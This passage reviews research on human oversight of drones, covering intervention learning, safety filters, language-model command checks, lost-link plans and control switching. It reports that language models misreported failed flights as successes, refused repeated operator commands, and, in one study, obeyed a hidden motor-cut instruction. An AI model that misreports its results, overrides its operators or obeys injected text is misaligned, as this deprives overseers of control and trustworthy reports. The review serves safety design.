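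Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, note that imitating corrections can teach an agent to recover from mistakes without teaching it to avoid them. Penalising interventions shows the agent what went wrong but not what to do instead. In one of their simulations, software acting as the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, which penalises interventions, avoided the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

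Their alternative, RIFT, starts with a policy that already has some idea of the task. It penalises both interventions and departures from that policy, so the agent changes its behaviour mainly where the supervisor objected. This also made it much less sensitive to the supervisor's mistakes:

| Supervisor's mistake | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
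| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

Late interventions are hard to learn from because the agent is penalized for what it was doing when the supervisor stepped in, rather than for the earlier mistake. Needless stops harmed RIFT the most, since each one ended the flight and kept RIFT from learning from the rest of it. The experiments used a simulated supervisor, so they don't show how well RIFT would work with people, who may be late, inattentive and overcautious all at once. RIFT also depends on a useful starting policy. When Pronovost and colleagues started with a policy trained only on the interventions, the success rate stayed near 50%.

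*A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation with trial and error to train agents. The study used the Cogment platform to simulate drones defending a restricted area. Control has three layers. A tactical layer sends each defender to the closest enemy, a learned agent flies it there, and a human supervisor can override both.

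During training, an adviser sometimes chooses the action when the agent would otherwise have tried something at random. The software stores the adviser's and the agent's experience separately, which lets designers decide how much of each to use. The general method then adjusts the policy to minimise

β × (−estimated value) + (1 − β) × (difference from the recorded action)²,

plus a small term that discourages extreme outputs. At β = 1 the agent learns only from reward, and at β = 0 it only imitates.

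Arabneydi and colleagues trained each version ten times, with 1,000 simulated battles per run. Agents that received advice 10% of the time learned faster and won more often than agents without advice. Agents that received it 20% of the time did better still, and their results varied less. Agents that always received advice did poorly in new situations because they had never explored on their own.

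The "human" advice in training came from a hand-written rule and a previously trained agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a moderate amount of competent advice helps, but weak evidence about advice from people. Islam and colleagues used corrections from volunteers, so their results are more relevant to human advice.

Arabneydi and colleagues also present two battles as evidence of human-AI cooperation. In one, 50 defenders that had trained with 20% advice stopped 100 attackers. No person could have directed so many drones at once, but the advice came from software, so the battle is weak evidence of cooperation with people. In the other, two of three attackers acted as decoys. The five defenders chased the decoys and lost, but won when a human operator helped. This is a plausible case for an override, since the closest-enemy rule was bound to send the defenders after the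 decoys, but Arabneydi and colleagues don't report how often the operator's help worked.

### When the agent learns the operator's habits

An agent that imitates its operator also learns the operator's habits. Suppose an operator always sends drones to the left of a hangar because the video link is poor on the right. After enough corrections, the agent will go left even on flights that need no video. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many flights, but consistent habits do not, and they are indistinguishable from skill in the training data.

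Learning from reward can correct a habit if the agent gets to try the alternative. An operator prevents this by overriding every attempt to pass on the right, or by always landing the drone at the checkpoint. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a similar problem in robots whose automatic corrections are based on a single imperfect demonstration. In experiments with a fixed starting position, the software disables corrections once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten of them. The robot can then look for a better way than the one demonstrated. A drone could do the same in a simulator, where failures do no damage.

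Operators should also be able to record why they stepped in. An agent should learn from an override that kept it from hitting a tree, but if it also learns from one made because a helicopter was landing that day, it might avoid a safe field for months. When the reason is unclear, designers can test the retrained agent in simulation with and without its new detour. If the detour adds time without making the flight safer, it is probably just a habit, unless the operator knew about a danger that the simulator leaves out.

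## Limits that hold whoever is in control

Operators and agents can both send a drone somewhere dangerous, so a drone also needs limits that apply to every command, whoever gave it. The usual ones are:

- a geofence, which is a boundary on the map that the drone must not cross, often with a minimum and maximum height
- a minimum separation between drones
- collision avoidance, which keeps the drone clear of obstacles and other aircraft.

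Runtime assurance can enforce these limits with a simple monitor that checks commands during flight and replaces any that would be unsafe. A well-known design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified is safe. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller doesn't have to do the complex one's job. It might only make the drone hover. Designers can then use a learned policy that nobody fully understands, because its commands take effect only while the monitor accepts them.

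Every command has to pass through the monitor. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a system in which language models fly drones through a server on the ground. The server enforces a geofence, but another program could send the drone commands without going through the server. A monitor on the drone, between the priority list and the flight controls, would check commands from both sources. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* proposes a guard outside the software, which could still reject unsafe commands if an attacker took over the software.

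Refusing a waypoint beyond the fence is enough to keep a hovering drone safe, but a drone already flying towards the fence has to brake. Ramos Silva and Burke's server mostly refuses bad commands, whereas under ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance, the monitor hands control to a recovery function.

### Finding the closest safe command

A drone's braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is how quickly it can slow down. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 100/8 = 12.5 metres. If half a second passes before braking starts, the drone covers another 5 metres, for a total of 17.5 metres. At 20 metres per second, the braking distance is 50 metres, four times as long.

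A safety filter can use the same calculation to find the highest approach speed from which the drone can still stop before the fence. Ignoring delay, this speed is √(2ad), where d is the distance to the fence and a is the drone's maximum deceleration. The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the request.

Suppose a drone is moving slowly, 8 metres from a fence, when its agent requests 10 metres a second towards the fence and 3 along it. The limit is √(2 × 4 × 8) = 8 metres a second. The filter reduces the requested speed towards the fence to 8 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. Stopping the drone would also be safe, but would interfere more than necessary. The limit falls to 4 metres a second at a distance of 2 metres and to zero at the fence, so the drone eventually flies along the fence. With a half-second delay, the limit at 8 metres would be about 6.2 metres a second.

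These results depend on the assumed deceleration. If a strong tailwind reduces it to 3 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 10 metres a second needs 16.7 metres to stop and overshoots a fence 12.5 metres away. Designers should therefore assume poor braking and draw the fence some distance inside the real boundary.

A drone needs more room to avoid another drone than a stationary obstacle because both drones are moving. Two drones flying straight at each other at 10 metres a second each need 12.5 metres to stop. To stay at least 5 metres apart, they have to start braking when they are 30 metres apart, or 40 metres with a half-second delay. Old data makes this worse, because a drone whose last report is three seconds old could be 30 metres from its reported position.

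Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, for example when a drone with a failing motor drifts towards another hovering beside the fence. Designers therefore have to rank the limits in advance. Crossing the fence by a few metres is usually better than a collision, unless there is a runway on the other side.

Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so they need a different escape. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on a modified F-16 fighter whose escape was a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicts whether the turn would still keep the aircraft within its limits. While there is plenty of room, the pilot's commands go through unchanged. As the room shrinks, the software mixes in more of the turn:

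command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape turn,

where λ rises from 0 to 1. This is easier to compute than the closest safe command. Blending can be dangerous when both commands have a fixed weight, as in the example of the tree, but here the escape turn takes over completely before it is too late to work.

In 14 tests over five flights, the filter enforced limits on height, position and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them. In one test, the pilot tried to roll towards a geofence for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft kept flying parallel to it. The g-force did exceed its limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft responded slightly late. Singletary and colleagues also report that a similar filter stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a fence. These flights are good evidence that a filter can keep one aircraft within fixed limits,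 but they didn't test separation from other moving aircraft.

### Turning an operator's request into a safe manoeuvre

An operator standing near a drone may say "go right", and software has to turn the command into a movement before it can check that the movement is safe. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* describes how to do this for speech, hand gestures and on-screen buttons, with a joystick planned for later. The hazards it lists are flying into the ground, hitting the operator and hitting another drone.

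The operator first pairs with one drone, which turns to face them. "Right" then means the operator's right. Each request stands for a small movement, in the example settings up to 1 metre horizontally or half a metre vertically. The software plans the movement and checks four things:

- Terrain: the drone stays high enough and clear of obstacles.
- Separation: its path stays far enough from those of nearby drones.
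- Flight envelope: the distance, speed and rate of turn are within their limits.
- Confidence: the software is sure enough of the request, the drone's position and the terrain, and its data on nearby drones is recent.

If the movement passes the checks, the drone carries it out. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens it step by step until it is safe, and refuses the request if no length is safe. It also blocks requests when its confidence is too low or its data is too old. The software keeps checking during the movement. If the drone is about to break a limit, it stops and hovers, then returns to its starting point when it is safe to do so.

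Shortening works well for a one-metre movement that the operator can see. It is riskier for a distant waypoint, because if the drone stops after 120 of 300 metres, the operator might assume it has arrived. The display should show where the drone stopped and why.

The model also keeps each movement within a set distance of its starting point, such as 5 metres. However, the starting point moves with every new command, so an operator who says "go right" 20 times can move the drone 20 metres. The drone still needs a geofence to limit how far a series of commands can move it.

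The researchers evaluated a laboratory prototype with a simple simulated drone. When they added obstacles, the prototype stopped or limited the operator's manoeuvres. It did not account for wind, GPS errors or radio delays, and they tested gestures only at close range in ideal conditions. The model is a useful specification, but the evaluation is very weak evidence of how many accidents it would prevent.

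### Checking orders that pass through a language model

A language model that turns spoken orders into waypoints can get the destination wrong or choose the wrong drone, even when the waypoint is safe. A geofence can't detect either mistake, so spoken orders need a check on their meaning as well as their safety.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that identifies the action, the drone and any further details in a spoken order, and assigns a confidence score. It executes an order with a high score, asks the operator to confirm one with a middling score, and asks the operator to repeat one with a low score. Critical actions, such as aborting a mission, need confirmation whatever the score.

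In tests with synthetic voices in 11 accents, the software correctly identified both the action and the drone 70.48% of the time in clean audio and 62.85% in noisy audio. Without instructions to correct for similar sounds, such as "drone too" for "drone two", the figures were 50.56% and 42.47%. The tests included some deliberately incomplete or corrupted orders, and no drones flew, so the error rate in real use could be higher or lower. But software that gets about a third of test orders wrong should not act on orders without confirmation. The confidence score is only a partial safeguard, because it comes from the same language model that may have misunderstood the order.

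The software also confused "abort", which makes a drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. Asking for confirmation prevents an accidental landing but delays a necessary one. A quadrotor could avoid most of this problem by hovering as soon as it receives either order, until the operator confirms which one they meant.

Ramos Silva and Burke's experiments show why the safety check must be separate from the language model. They told 11 models to fly a simulated drone to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside its geofence. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials, and the server blocked the order in the other 62. With an older server that had no geofence, the same order led the drone to leave its permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials.

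The server's confirmation step, which required the model to send back a code before a dangerous command, was much less effective. Ramos Silva and Burke hid a motor-cut instruction in the text that the models received, and some models returned the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Confirmation therefore needs to come from a person through a channel that the model can't use, such as a physical button. The display should also take its information from the drone, because the models reported 62 of the study's 124 failed flights as successes.

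Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose a way to combine both checks but have not tested it. Software checks that each waypoint is inside the operating area, outside any no-fly zone and, by default, between 30 and 120 metres above the ground. If a waypoint fails, the software prompts the operator about it. If it passes, the operator sees the proposed commands and approves them. For orders to several drones, a map shows a line from each drone to its destination, which makes it easier to notice when the wrong drone is about to leave.

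Software that corrects an order should tell the operator what it changed. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a language-model planner for a simulated drone. If the planner outputs a height outside the permitted range, a separate check changes it to the nearest permitted height. If a command would take the drone across the geofence, the check cancels it and the planner has to plan again. A small change of height may be harmless, but it could leave the camera too high to see what the operator wanted to inspect.

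### Whether an operator may switch the limits off

The argument for letting operators switch off safety software is that it can be wrong. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan) reports four live flights with three drones. On two of them, the language-model agent refused to take control from the human pilots because it judged that the safety conditions were not met. The operator repeated the command, but the agent still refused. Ludwig and colleagues suspect a discrepancy in the reported altitude. Each drone had its own safety pilot, but an operator without safety pilots would need another way to get past a false reading.

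An emergency can also make a correct limit harmful. Suppose a rescue helicopter is descending towards a drone, and the drone can only get out of the way by crossing the geofence. The operator may be able to see that the field on the other side is empty. In Singletary and colleagues' tests, the pilot could take over from the filter, and did so to end one test.

The case against an off switch is that the limits exist partly because people make mistakes. According to Singletary and colleagues, flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and high g-forces can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness. A disoriented pilot may feel sure that the safety system is wrong, and a drone operator can be just as confidently mistaken. Proposed flight rules that limit manual control are another reason to restrict what operators can do. Frequent false alarms might also lead operators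 to leave the limits off all the time.

It is usually better to correct a faulty reading than to remove the limit. If an altimeter shows that a flying drone is five metres underground, the operator could set the monitor to ignore that sensor and use another one. In an emergency, the operator could suspend one limit on one drone for 30 seconds, after which the limit would resume automatically. Agents should have no access to this control.

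The software should keep enforcing minimum separation when an operator takes control, because operators rarely have time to judge it better than the software can. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 10 metres a second, close a 40-metre gap in two seconds. The operator should always be able to order a landing or a return. The command to cut the motors needs more protection, since it makes a quadrotor fall.

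### What a drone does when the link fails

If a drone receives no signal from the operator's station for a set time, it can treat its radio link as lost and switch to the instructions it received before take-off. Links can also fail in one direction, so an operator may still see live video from a drone that no longer receives commands. The drone should acknowledge every command, and the display should warn the operator when an acknowledgement is missing.

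| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The operator has approved the area and expects gaps in contact | The drone carries on with something the operator would have stopped |
| Hold | The gap will probably be short | The battery runs down |
| Return | The route home is clear | Jamming may also affect GPS, or the route may cross other traffic |
| Land | The ground below is clear | The drone may come down on people, a road or water |

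Ramos Silva and Burke set their GPS-guided drones to land if the link failed. Landing was sensible in a netted cage 6 metres wide but would be a bad choice over a river.

A drone can also use several responses in turn. In the woodland search, it could continue within its approved area for a few minutes, return to where it last had a good signal, and then fly home. The battery limits how long this can take. A drone 3 kilometres from home needs five minutes to return at 10 metres a second. If it has 12 minutes of battery left and keeps two in reserve, it can spend another five minutes searching or waiting. If a headwind halves its ground speed, the return takes ten minutes and it has to leave immediately.

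A drone needs its plan on board to continue its mission if it loses its radio link. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, a 37.8-minute mission finished successfully even though the program that had started it was disconnected for four minutes. But the server still held the plan and stayed in contact with the drone, so the result is only weak evidence about losing the radio link.

The drone can normally finish waypoints that the operator has already queued if it has acknowledged them, they have not expired and they lie within the approved area. It should skip a waypoint that only made sense with the operator present, such as a place to hover while the operator examines the video. If the rules require confirmation before handback, the drone should go straight to its lost-link plan, since no confirmation can arrive.

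The drone also needs more than one trigger for returning home. On one of Ludwig and colleagues' flights, wind made a drone miss its final waypoint, so its automatic return did not start and it needed a manual override. If the link had been lost, nobody could have given that override, but a time limit and a battery limit would still have sent the drone home.

Commands sent while the link is down can become dangerous when it comes back. An operator who gets no response may send the same drone to three different places, and the radio could then deliver all three commands at once. Each command should carry a number and an expiry time, so that the drone ignores outdated ones. The drone should also report its position and remaining waypoints before it accepts new ones.

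### Bringing a whole team home

If all the drones lose their links and return to the same launch point, they can collide. Krishnan and Ting describe a similar problem with their 2014 system, in which drones sent to the same waypoint would collide there. They first added small random offsets, and now propose placing the drones on a ring around the waypoint, at least 8 metres apart.

The same idea works for landing. Five drones on a ring with a radius of 8 metres would land 9.4 metres apart. The ring has room for six drones at the minimum distance, and a seventh would need a larger ring. GPS errors of a few metres would use up much of the gap, so a real team might want more space. Designers should assign the landing points before take-off, because the drones may not be able to communicate when they need to land.

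The drones also need separate heights for the flight home, such as 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 metres. This doesn't prevent collisions during the descent, when the highest drone passes through the heights of all the others. Each drone should have a route that avoids the other landing points, or its own time to land. If each landing gets one minute, the fifth drone may have to wait four minutes, and its battery reserve must cover that wait.

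If the drones can't communicate with each other either, their data on each other's positions quickly becomes useless. The mediation model blocks a manoeuvre when this data is too old, but a drone can't stay in the air indefinitely. A team therefore needs the same exception as Ramos Silva and Burke's server, which rejects commands that would start a movement when information from the drone is out of date, but still allows the drone to land or return.

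Some permissions should lapse as soon as the link fails, because they depend on an operator being there to watch or change their mind. These include:

- permission to drop a parcel or do anything else that nobody can undo
- any temporary suspension of a safety limit
- temporary access to airspace that other aircraft use
- an order to stay despite a low battery, unless the plan is for the drone to land nearby and act as a beacon.

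The drone can keep its permission to search the approved area, avoid collisions and return while its link is down. Permissions that have lapsed should stay off after the link comes back until the operator renews them.

### A flight test of autonomy for jammed links

The US defence company Shield AI makes Hivemind, software meant to keep drones working when an enemy jams their radio links or GPS. In June 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that it had tested Hivemind in Segovia, Spain, on the Hornet, an interceptor drone made by the European company Destinus. By the company's account, the drone followed the terrain by itself, received new targets in flight and carried out its final manoeuvre on the operator's command.

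A drone needs a working link to receive new targets and a final command, so these parts of the test don't show what it would do without a link. The announcement mentions "radio testing" but not whether anyone jammed the links, how many flights there were or how many failed. Shield AI planned to study repeatability and reliability in the next phase, in Ukraine. The test is therefore evidence that the software can perform these steps in flight, but not that it can handle a lost link reliably.

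An earlier flight in Oklahoma relied instead on keeping the link working. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes how a V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically, relayed messages between a ground station and several Hornets. MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) adds that the team received its plans before launch and updates in flight. A relay can extend an operator's reach, but if it fails, every drone that depends on it may lose contact at the same time.

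Changing the limits also requires a link to the drone. In March, Shield AI (2026) reported that a Hornet had found new routes around geofences that changed during its flight. A drone that has lost contact would still be using the old geofences. The operator's display should therefore show which version each drone has, and the operator should keep other aircraft out of the way of any drone with an old version until it receives the new one.

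## Deciding when the operator should step in

An override helps only if it takes effect before whatever the operator wants to prevent. Before giving the operator a veto, designers should therefore add up the time needed to use it:

noticing + understanding + deciding + entering the command + radio delay + manoeuvre ≤ time available.

NASA (2016) divides a drone pilot's response to a traffic alert in a similar way, from the alert to the first command and then to the end of the manoeuvre. A NASA simulation provides useful figures for the stages up to that first command. Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, had 15 active-duty drone pilots steer large simulated aircraft away from other traffic. They measured the time from the alert until the pilot sent an avoidance command:

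| Situation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Urgent warning | 10 seconds |
| Less urgent caution | 18 seconds |
| Second of two simultaneous threats | 30 seconds |

The overall average was 12 seconds with one aircraft and 15 seconds with three or five. The pilots heard an alarm and saw which headings were safe, so operators with a poorer display would probably take longer. But the pilots also had to coordinate with air traffic control, which a search team might not need to do.

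### A veto that arrives in time and one that doesn't

Suppose a search drone signals that it will cross a clearing 500 metres ahead, where the operator knows a rescue helicopter is about to land. The drone flies at 10 metres a second. If the operator takes 15 seconds to send a stop command and the radio takes another second to deliver it, the drone has covered 160 metres when it starts to brake. It needs another 12.5 metres to stop, so it comes to rest more than 300 metres short of the clearing.

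If the drone announces the same plan only 120 metres away, it reaches the clearing after 12 seconds, and the stop command arrives four seconds too late. It has to announce the plan at least 172.5 metres before the clearing, or 322.5 metres if the operator needs 30 seconds because another drone also has a problem. A drone that can't give that much notice should wait outside the clearing until the veto period ends.

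Designers also shouldn't set a veto period equal to the average response time, because many responses take longer than average. The authority table's 30-second veto period for low-battery returns would probably be long enough for a single alert, but often too short for the second of two.

Operators can have more time to react to a disturbed animal than to a nearby aircraft. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* analysed seven missions, and animals fled in four of them. Their alertness crossed the system's threshold 22 to 91 seconds before they fled, 51 on average. An operator who needed 15 seconds to respond could have slowed or withdrawn the drone in all four cases, although the analysis doesn't show whether this would have calmed the animals.

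An operator's veto is too slow to separate two drones that are seconds from colliding. Ramos Silva and Burke similarly conclude that their language-model system suits commands on a timescale of seconds, and that a stop with a guaranteed response time must work independently of the model and its server.

### Who can start a switch

The operator, the agent or an automatic trigger can start a change of control, and a drone team usually needs all three.

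An operator might send a drone to check a report from social media, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest. But if only the operator can start a switch in control, a problem may go unnoticed while the operator is looking at another drone. Needless overrides can also do harm.

An agent can request help when it detects that it is in difficulty. For instance, if several drones report a victim at once, they can ask the operator whether they have all found the same person. However, a learned policy may be confident and wrong, in which case the agent won't request help. An agent that requests help too often may make its operator complacent.

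An automatic trigger, such as a low battery or a large error in the drone's position, works even if neither the operator nor the agent has noticed a problem. However, it may hand a drone to a person who isn't ready to fly it. A safer trigger makes the drone hover, or activates the safety controller, until the operator accepts control. About 70% of the pilots in Monk and colleagues' study said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance when a threat required immediate action. They also wanted the display to switch automatically to the aircraft in danger.

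### Switching as a cooperative game

In two papers from August 2026, Banik and Hovakimyan try to calculate when control should switch between a person and an autonomous agent. *Flip-Team* develops the general theory, and *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* applies it to a simulated drone. The papers treat the person and the agent as players in a game, with both acting to minimise the same total cost.

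The model keeps track of the machine's physical state, such as its height and speed, and of who is in control. At each step it counts:

- a running cost for things like flying off course or using energy, which can differ between the person and the agent
- h, the cost of the person trying to take control, such as the attention it requires
- a, the cost of the agent taking part in a switch.

Suppose the agent is in control. Let V<sub>A</sub> be the expected future cost if it stays in control, and V<sub>H</sub> the expected future cost if the person takes over. Let p be the probability that the person gets control when acting without the agent's agreement. The costs of the three sensible choices are then:

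- the agent keeps control: V<sub>A</sub>
- the person overrides alone: pV<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p)V<sub>A</sub> + h
- both agree to switch: V<sub>H</sub> + h + a.

D is V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>H</sub>, the saving from having the person in control. Overriding without the agent's agreement is better than leaving the agent in control if D is greater than h/p, and better than an agreed switch if D is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if p is above the threshold h/(h + a).

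For a one-step example, let V<sub>A</sub> = 20, V<sub>H</sub> = 14, h = 3 and a = 2. The saving D is 6 and the threshold is 3/5, or 0.6.

| Choice | Cost if p = 0.7 | Cost if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps control | 20 | 20 |
| Person overrides alone | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Both agree to switch | 19 | 19 |

If an override has a 0.7 probability of success, the person should override. If the probability is only 0.3, the attempt would probably fail and still incur a penalty of 3, so the two should agree to switch.

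The second case also reveals a mistake in the published rule, which leaves the agent in control whenever D is less than h/p. Here h/p is 10, so following the rule would cost 20, while an agreed switch would cost 19. The proof compares overriding with each of the other two choices, but doesn't compare those two with each other. A designer can avoid this mistake by calculating all three costs and choosing the option with the lowest.

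### What the probability means and how to estimate it

The two papers use the same equations but define p differently. In *Flip-Team*, p is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which might depend on interface delays. In *Principled Authority Switching*, p is the probability that the person uses their power to override.

The threshold makes sense only under the first definition. A failed attempt still takes up the person's attention, so it is reasonable to count h for it, but h shouldn't count when the person never tries. If the model counts h only when the person acts, an override is better than leaving the agent in control whenever D is greater than h, however small p is, so there is no threshold on p.

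The companion paper proposes two ways to estimate p. One uses repeated flights of the same task. For each moment in the task, the software counts the flights in which the agent was in control and had not asked to hand over, then calculates the share in which the person overrode it. If this happened in 12 of 40 flights, the estimate is 0.3. The other method updates the estimate during a flight:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person overrides, otherwise 0).

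Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the estimate changes. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the software should stop relying on the person to override, and it may need to alert them. With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.17 after ten steps without an override. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, that takes one second, so designers have to choose λ to suit the step length.

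A bigger problem is that both methods treat an attentive operator with no reason to intervene as unlikely to intervene. The better the agent flies, the less attentive its operator appears, and the more needless alerts the operator gets. Both methods would work better if they counted only occasions when an override was needed, including deliberate tests in a simulator.

### How the switching rules performed

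The companion paper tested its rule on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend to a set height. A second control program represented the human, correcting errors faster but at a higher cost. The values h = 0.3 and a = 0.2 again gave a threshold of 0.6. During the descent, p changed from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 0.4.

| Method | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Switching rule | 40.5 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 |
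| Agent always in control | 45.6 |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 |

In the paper's results, the rule cost 6% less than constant human control and 11% less than constant agent control. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which contradict these results. The simple error trigger did worst of all, which shows the risk of switching control without considering the cost of the switch.

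Each flight lasted only three seconds, and control switched an average of 1.8 times. The pilots in Monk and colleagues' study needed about ten seconds to respond to even an urgent warning, so no real operator could follow this schedule. The software also had the value of p in advance, so this test doesn't measure how well the estimates work.

In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan tested the theory on a simulated lane-keeping car. Their rule reduced a measure of the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with constant agent control, but only about 1% compared with constant human control. They set p to 0.6, below the threshold of 0.667 for that task, so overriding without the agent's agreement was never the best choice. In a simpler simulation with a threshold of 0.636, such overrides became worthwhile only at about p = 0.68, because the cost reduction also has to fall within the right range.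 These tests are reasonable evidence that planning switches can reduce costs in the model, but very weak evidence about teams with real people.

### Is overriding a stable probability?

A single value of p is unlikely to describe a person well. In Monk and colleagues' study, pilots responded much more slowly to a second threat than to a first, so their chance of acting in time depended on what else was happening.

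The model also treats attempts as independent. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts a second, the chance of at least one success within a second is 97%. But if an attempt fails because the operator is looking at the wrong drone or the interface is broken, the next attempt, a tenth of a second later, will probably fail for the same reason.

Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2023) use a more detailed model of a remote pilot, with separate settings for awareness, decisions, types of response and delays. Their later paper, *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (2024), shows that these settings can change the outcome of a simulated encounter. With some settings and flight paths, the drone swings back and forth and never passes the other aircraft. They recommend testing a wide range of assumptions about the pilot.

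For a drone team, a more useful number is the probability that the operator sends a correct command before a given deadline. Designers should measure it separately for each type of alert, with the operator idle and with the operator busy. An operator might meet a 30-second deadline 95% of the time when idle and 50% of the time while dealing with another drone, so an average of the two would mislead designers about both situations.

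### Why people step in late or wrongly

People who watch a machine work can lose track of what it is doing because they no longer get the feedback that comes from controlling it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop effect, even when the person is formally on the loop. A study by Monk and colleagues shows how much alerts can help. Pilots with five aircraft responded to traffic alerts almost as fast as they did with one. But no alarm sounded when an aircraft had finished circling a target, and pilots with five aircraft left them there an average of three and a half minutes too long, compared with 16 seconds when they had one.

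An early response can still be wrong. The pilots lost the required separation in 3 of 265 encounters. One loss was due to a late response, and the other two happened because pilots sent their aircraft back on course too soon.

Drones may also be harder to monitor than ground vehicles. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch a simulated car and a simulated drone as other vehicles closed in. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, where threats could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of 8 positions on the ground. A vest that signaled threat locations by vibrating improved their awareness ratings without increasing workload, even with the screens off. However, nobody had to intervene, so the study doesn't show whether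 the vest would make overrides faster or better.

Other evidence suggests that trained people can stay alert. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) worked with the delivery company Wing to test pilots in hour-long simulations (*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*). The pilots had good to very good awareness and generally normal workloads, even when a large fleet was in the air. But Wing's drones handle many unexpected events themselves, and the pilots knew roughly when the weather report would change. The study is therefore better evidence about a predictable delivery service than about rare surprises in a search.

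People also fail to step in because they rely too much on automation, a problem known as complacency. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people recordings, each about 90 seconds long, of simulated searches by DroneResponse, the rescue system described earlier. Seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings, and 78 online workers without it watched one each.

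In one recording, a drone misidentified an object as a person and started tracking it. Five of the seven experts believed that a person was there. The online workers correctly answered 23% of questions about what was happening in this recording, compared with 62.5% for another in which a drone correctly detected mist. The video itself may explain some of this difference, because many workers who saw the false detection said they had trouble recognising objects. Most of the workers looked at the video or wanted to, so ignoring the evidence doesn't fully explain their wrong answers.

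Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. In one recording with two events, only 25% of the online workers noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking. An operator who misses such a switch may think the drone is still searching when it has left part of its area unsearched. A permanent label such as "tracking, search paused" would make the change easier to notice than a message that disappears.

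### How much the drones should explain

Explanations can help operators find mistakes, but reading them takes time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang compared two designs in recordings where two drones reported events at about the same time. The minimal design put a short label beside each drone naming the event and the drone's response, such as flying lower in response to mist. The detailed design added a box with pictures, reasons and planned changes in flight. Of the online workers, 64% understood both events and the drones' responses with the minimal design, compared with 48% with the detailed one.

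This fits the workers' complaints that things happened too fast and that they had to look back and forth between the map and the video. *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, also notes that separate maps, camera views and status panels make it hard to keep track of a fleet. But the 16-point difference is weak evidence by itself, because there were only about 16 workers per recording on average and it could easily be due to chance. Reported workload was also nearly the same, with a median of 86 for the minimal design and 84.5 for the detailed one.

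Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made over-reliance worse. Their experiment can't show this, because every recording included some explanation. Testing it would require a comparison with drones that gave no explanation.

Their design shows the detailed box only when a drone's confidence is low. This reduces clutter, but it gives the operator less evidence of a mistake when a drone is confident and wrong. The level of detail should also depend on the consequences of the decision. A change of height needs only a label, while a report of a possible victim should always include a picture. A direct request for help can be simpler still, such as a blinking icon. When a blinking icon signalled that a drone with a mechanical failure needed manual control, six of the seven experts noticed and said they would take over.

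In a later experiment, a little more information helped when people had only one drone to deal with. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed 400 untrained people videos of simulated drones in trouble. Each request for help lasted ten seconds, and participants then had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

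| Request for help | Correct, all 20 situations | Correct, 13 selected situations |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 49% | 49% |
| Beep and highlighted sensor readings | 51% | 57% |
| Beep, highlighting and a spoken reason | 57% | 68% |

Gundappa and colleagues left seven of the 20 situations out of their selected set because understanding the problem in those seven didn't lead clearly to the right answer. They made the selection after looking at the results, so the figures for all 20 are a safer guide to the overall benefit. The spoken message was one short sentence, such as a warning about strong wind at high altitude. Cutting it to a few words didn't make people faster or more accurate.

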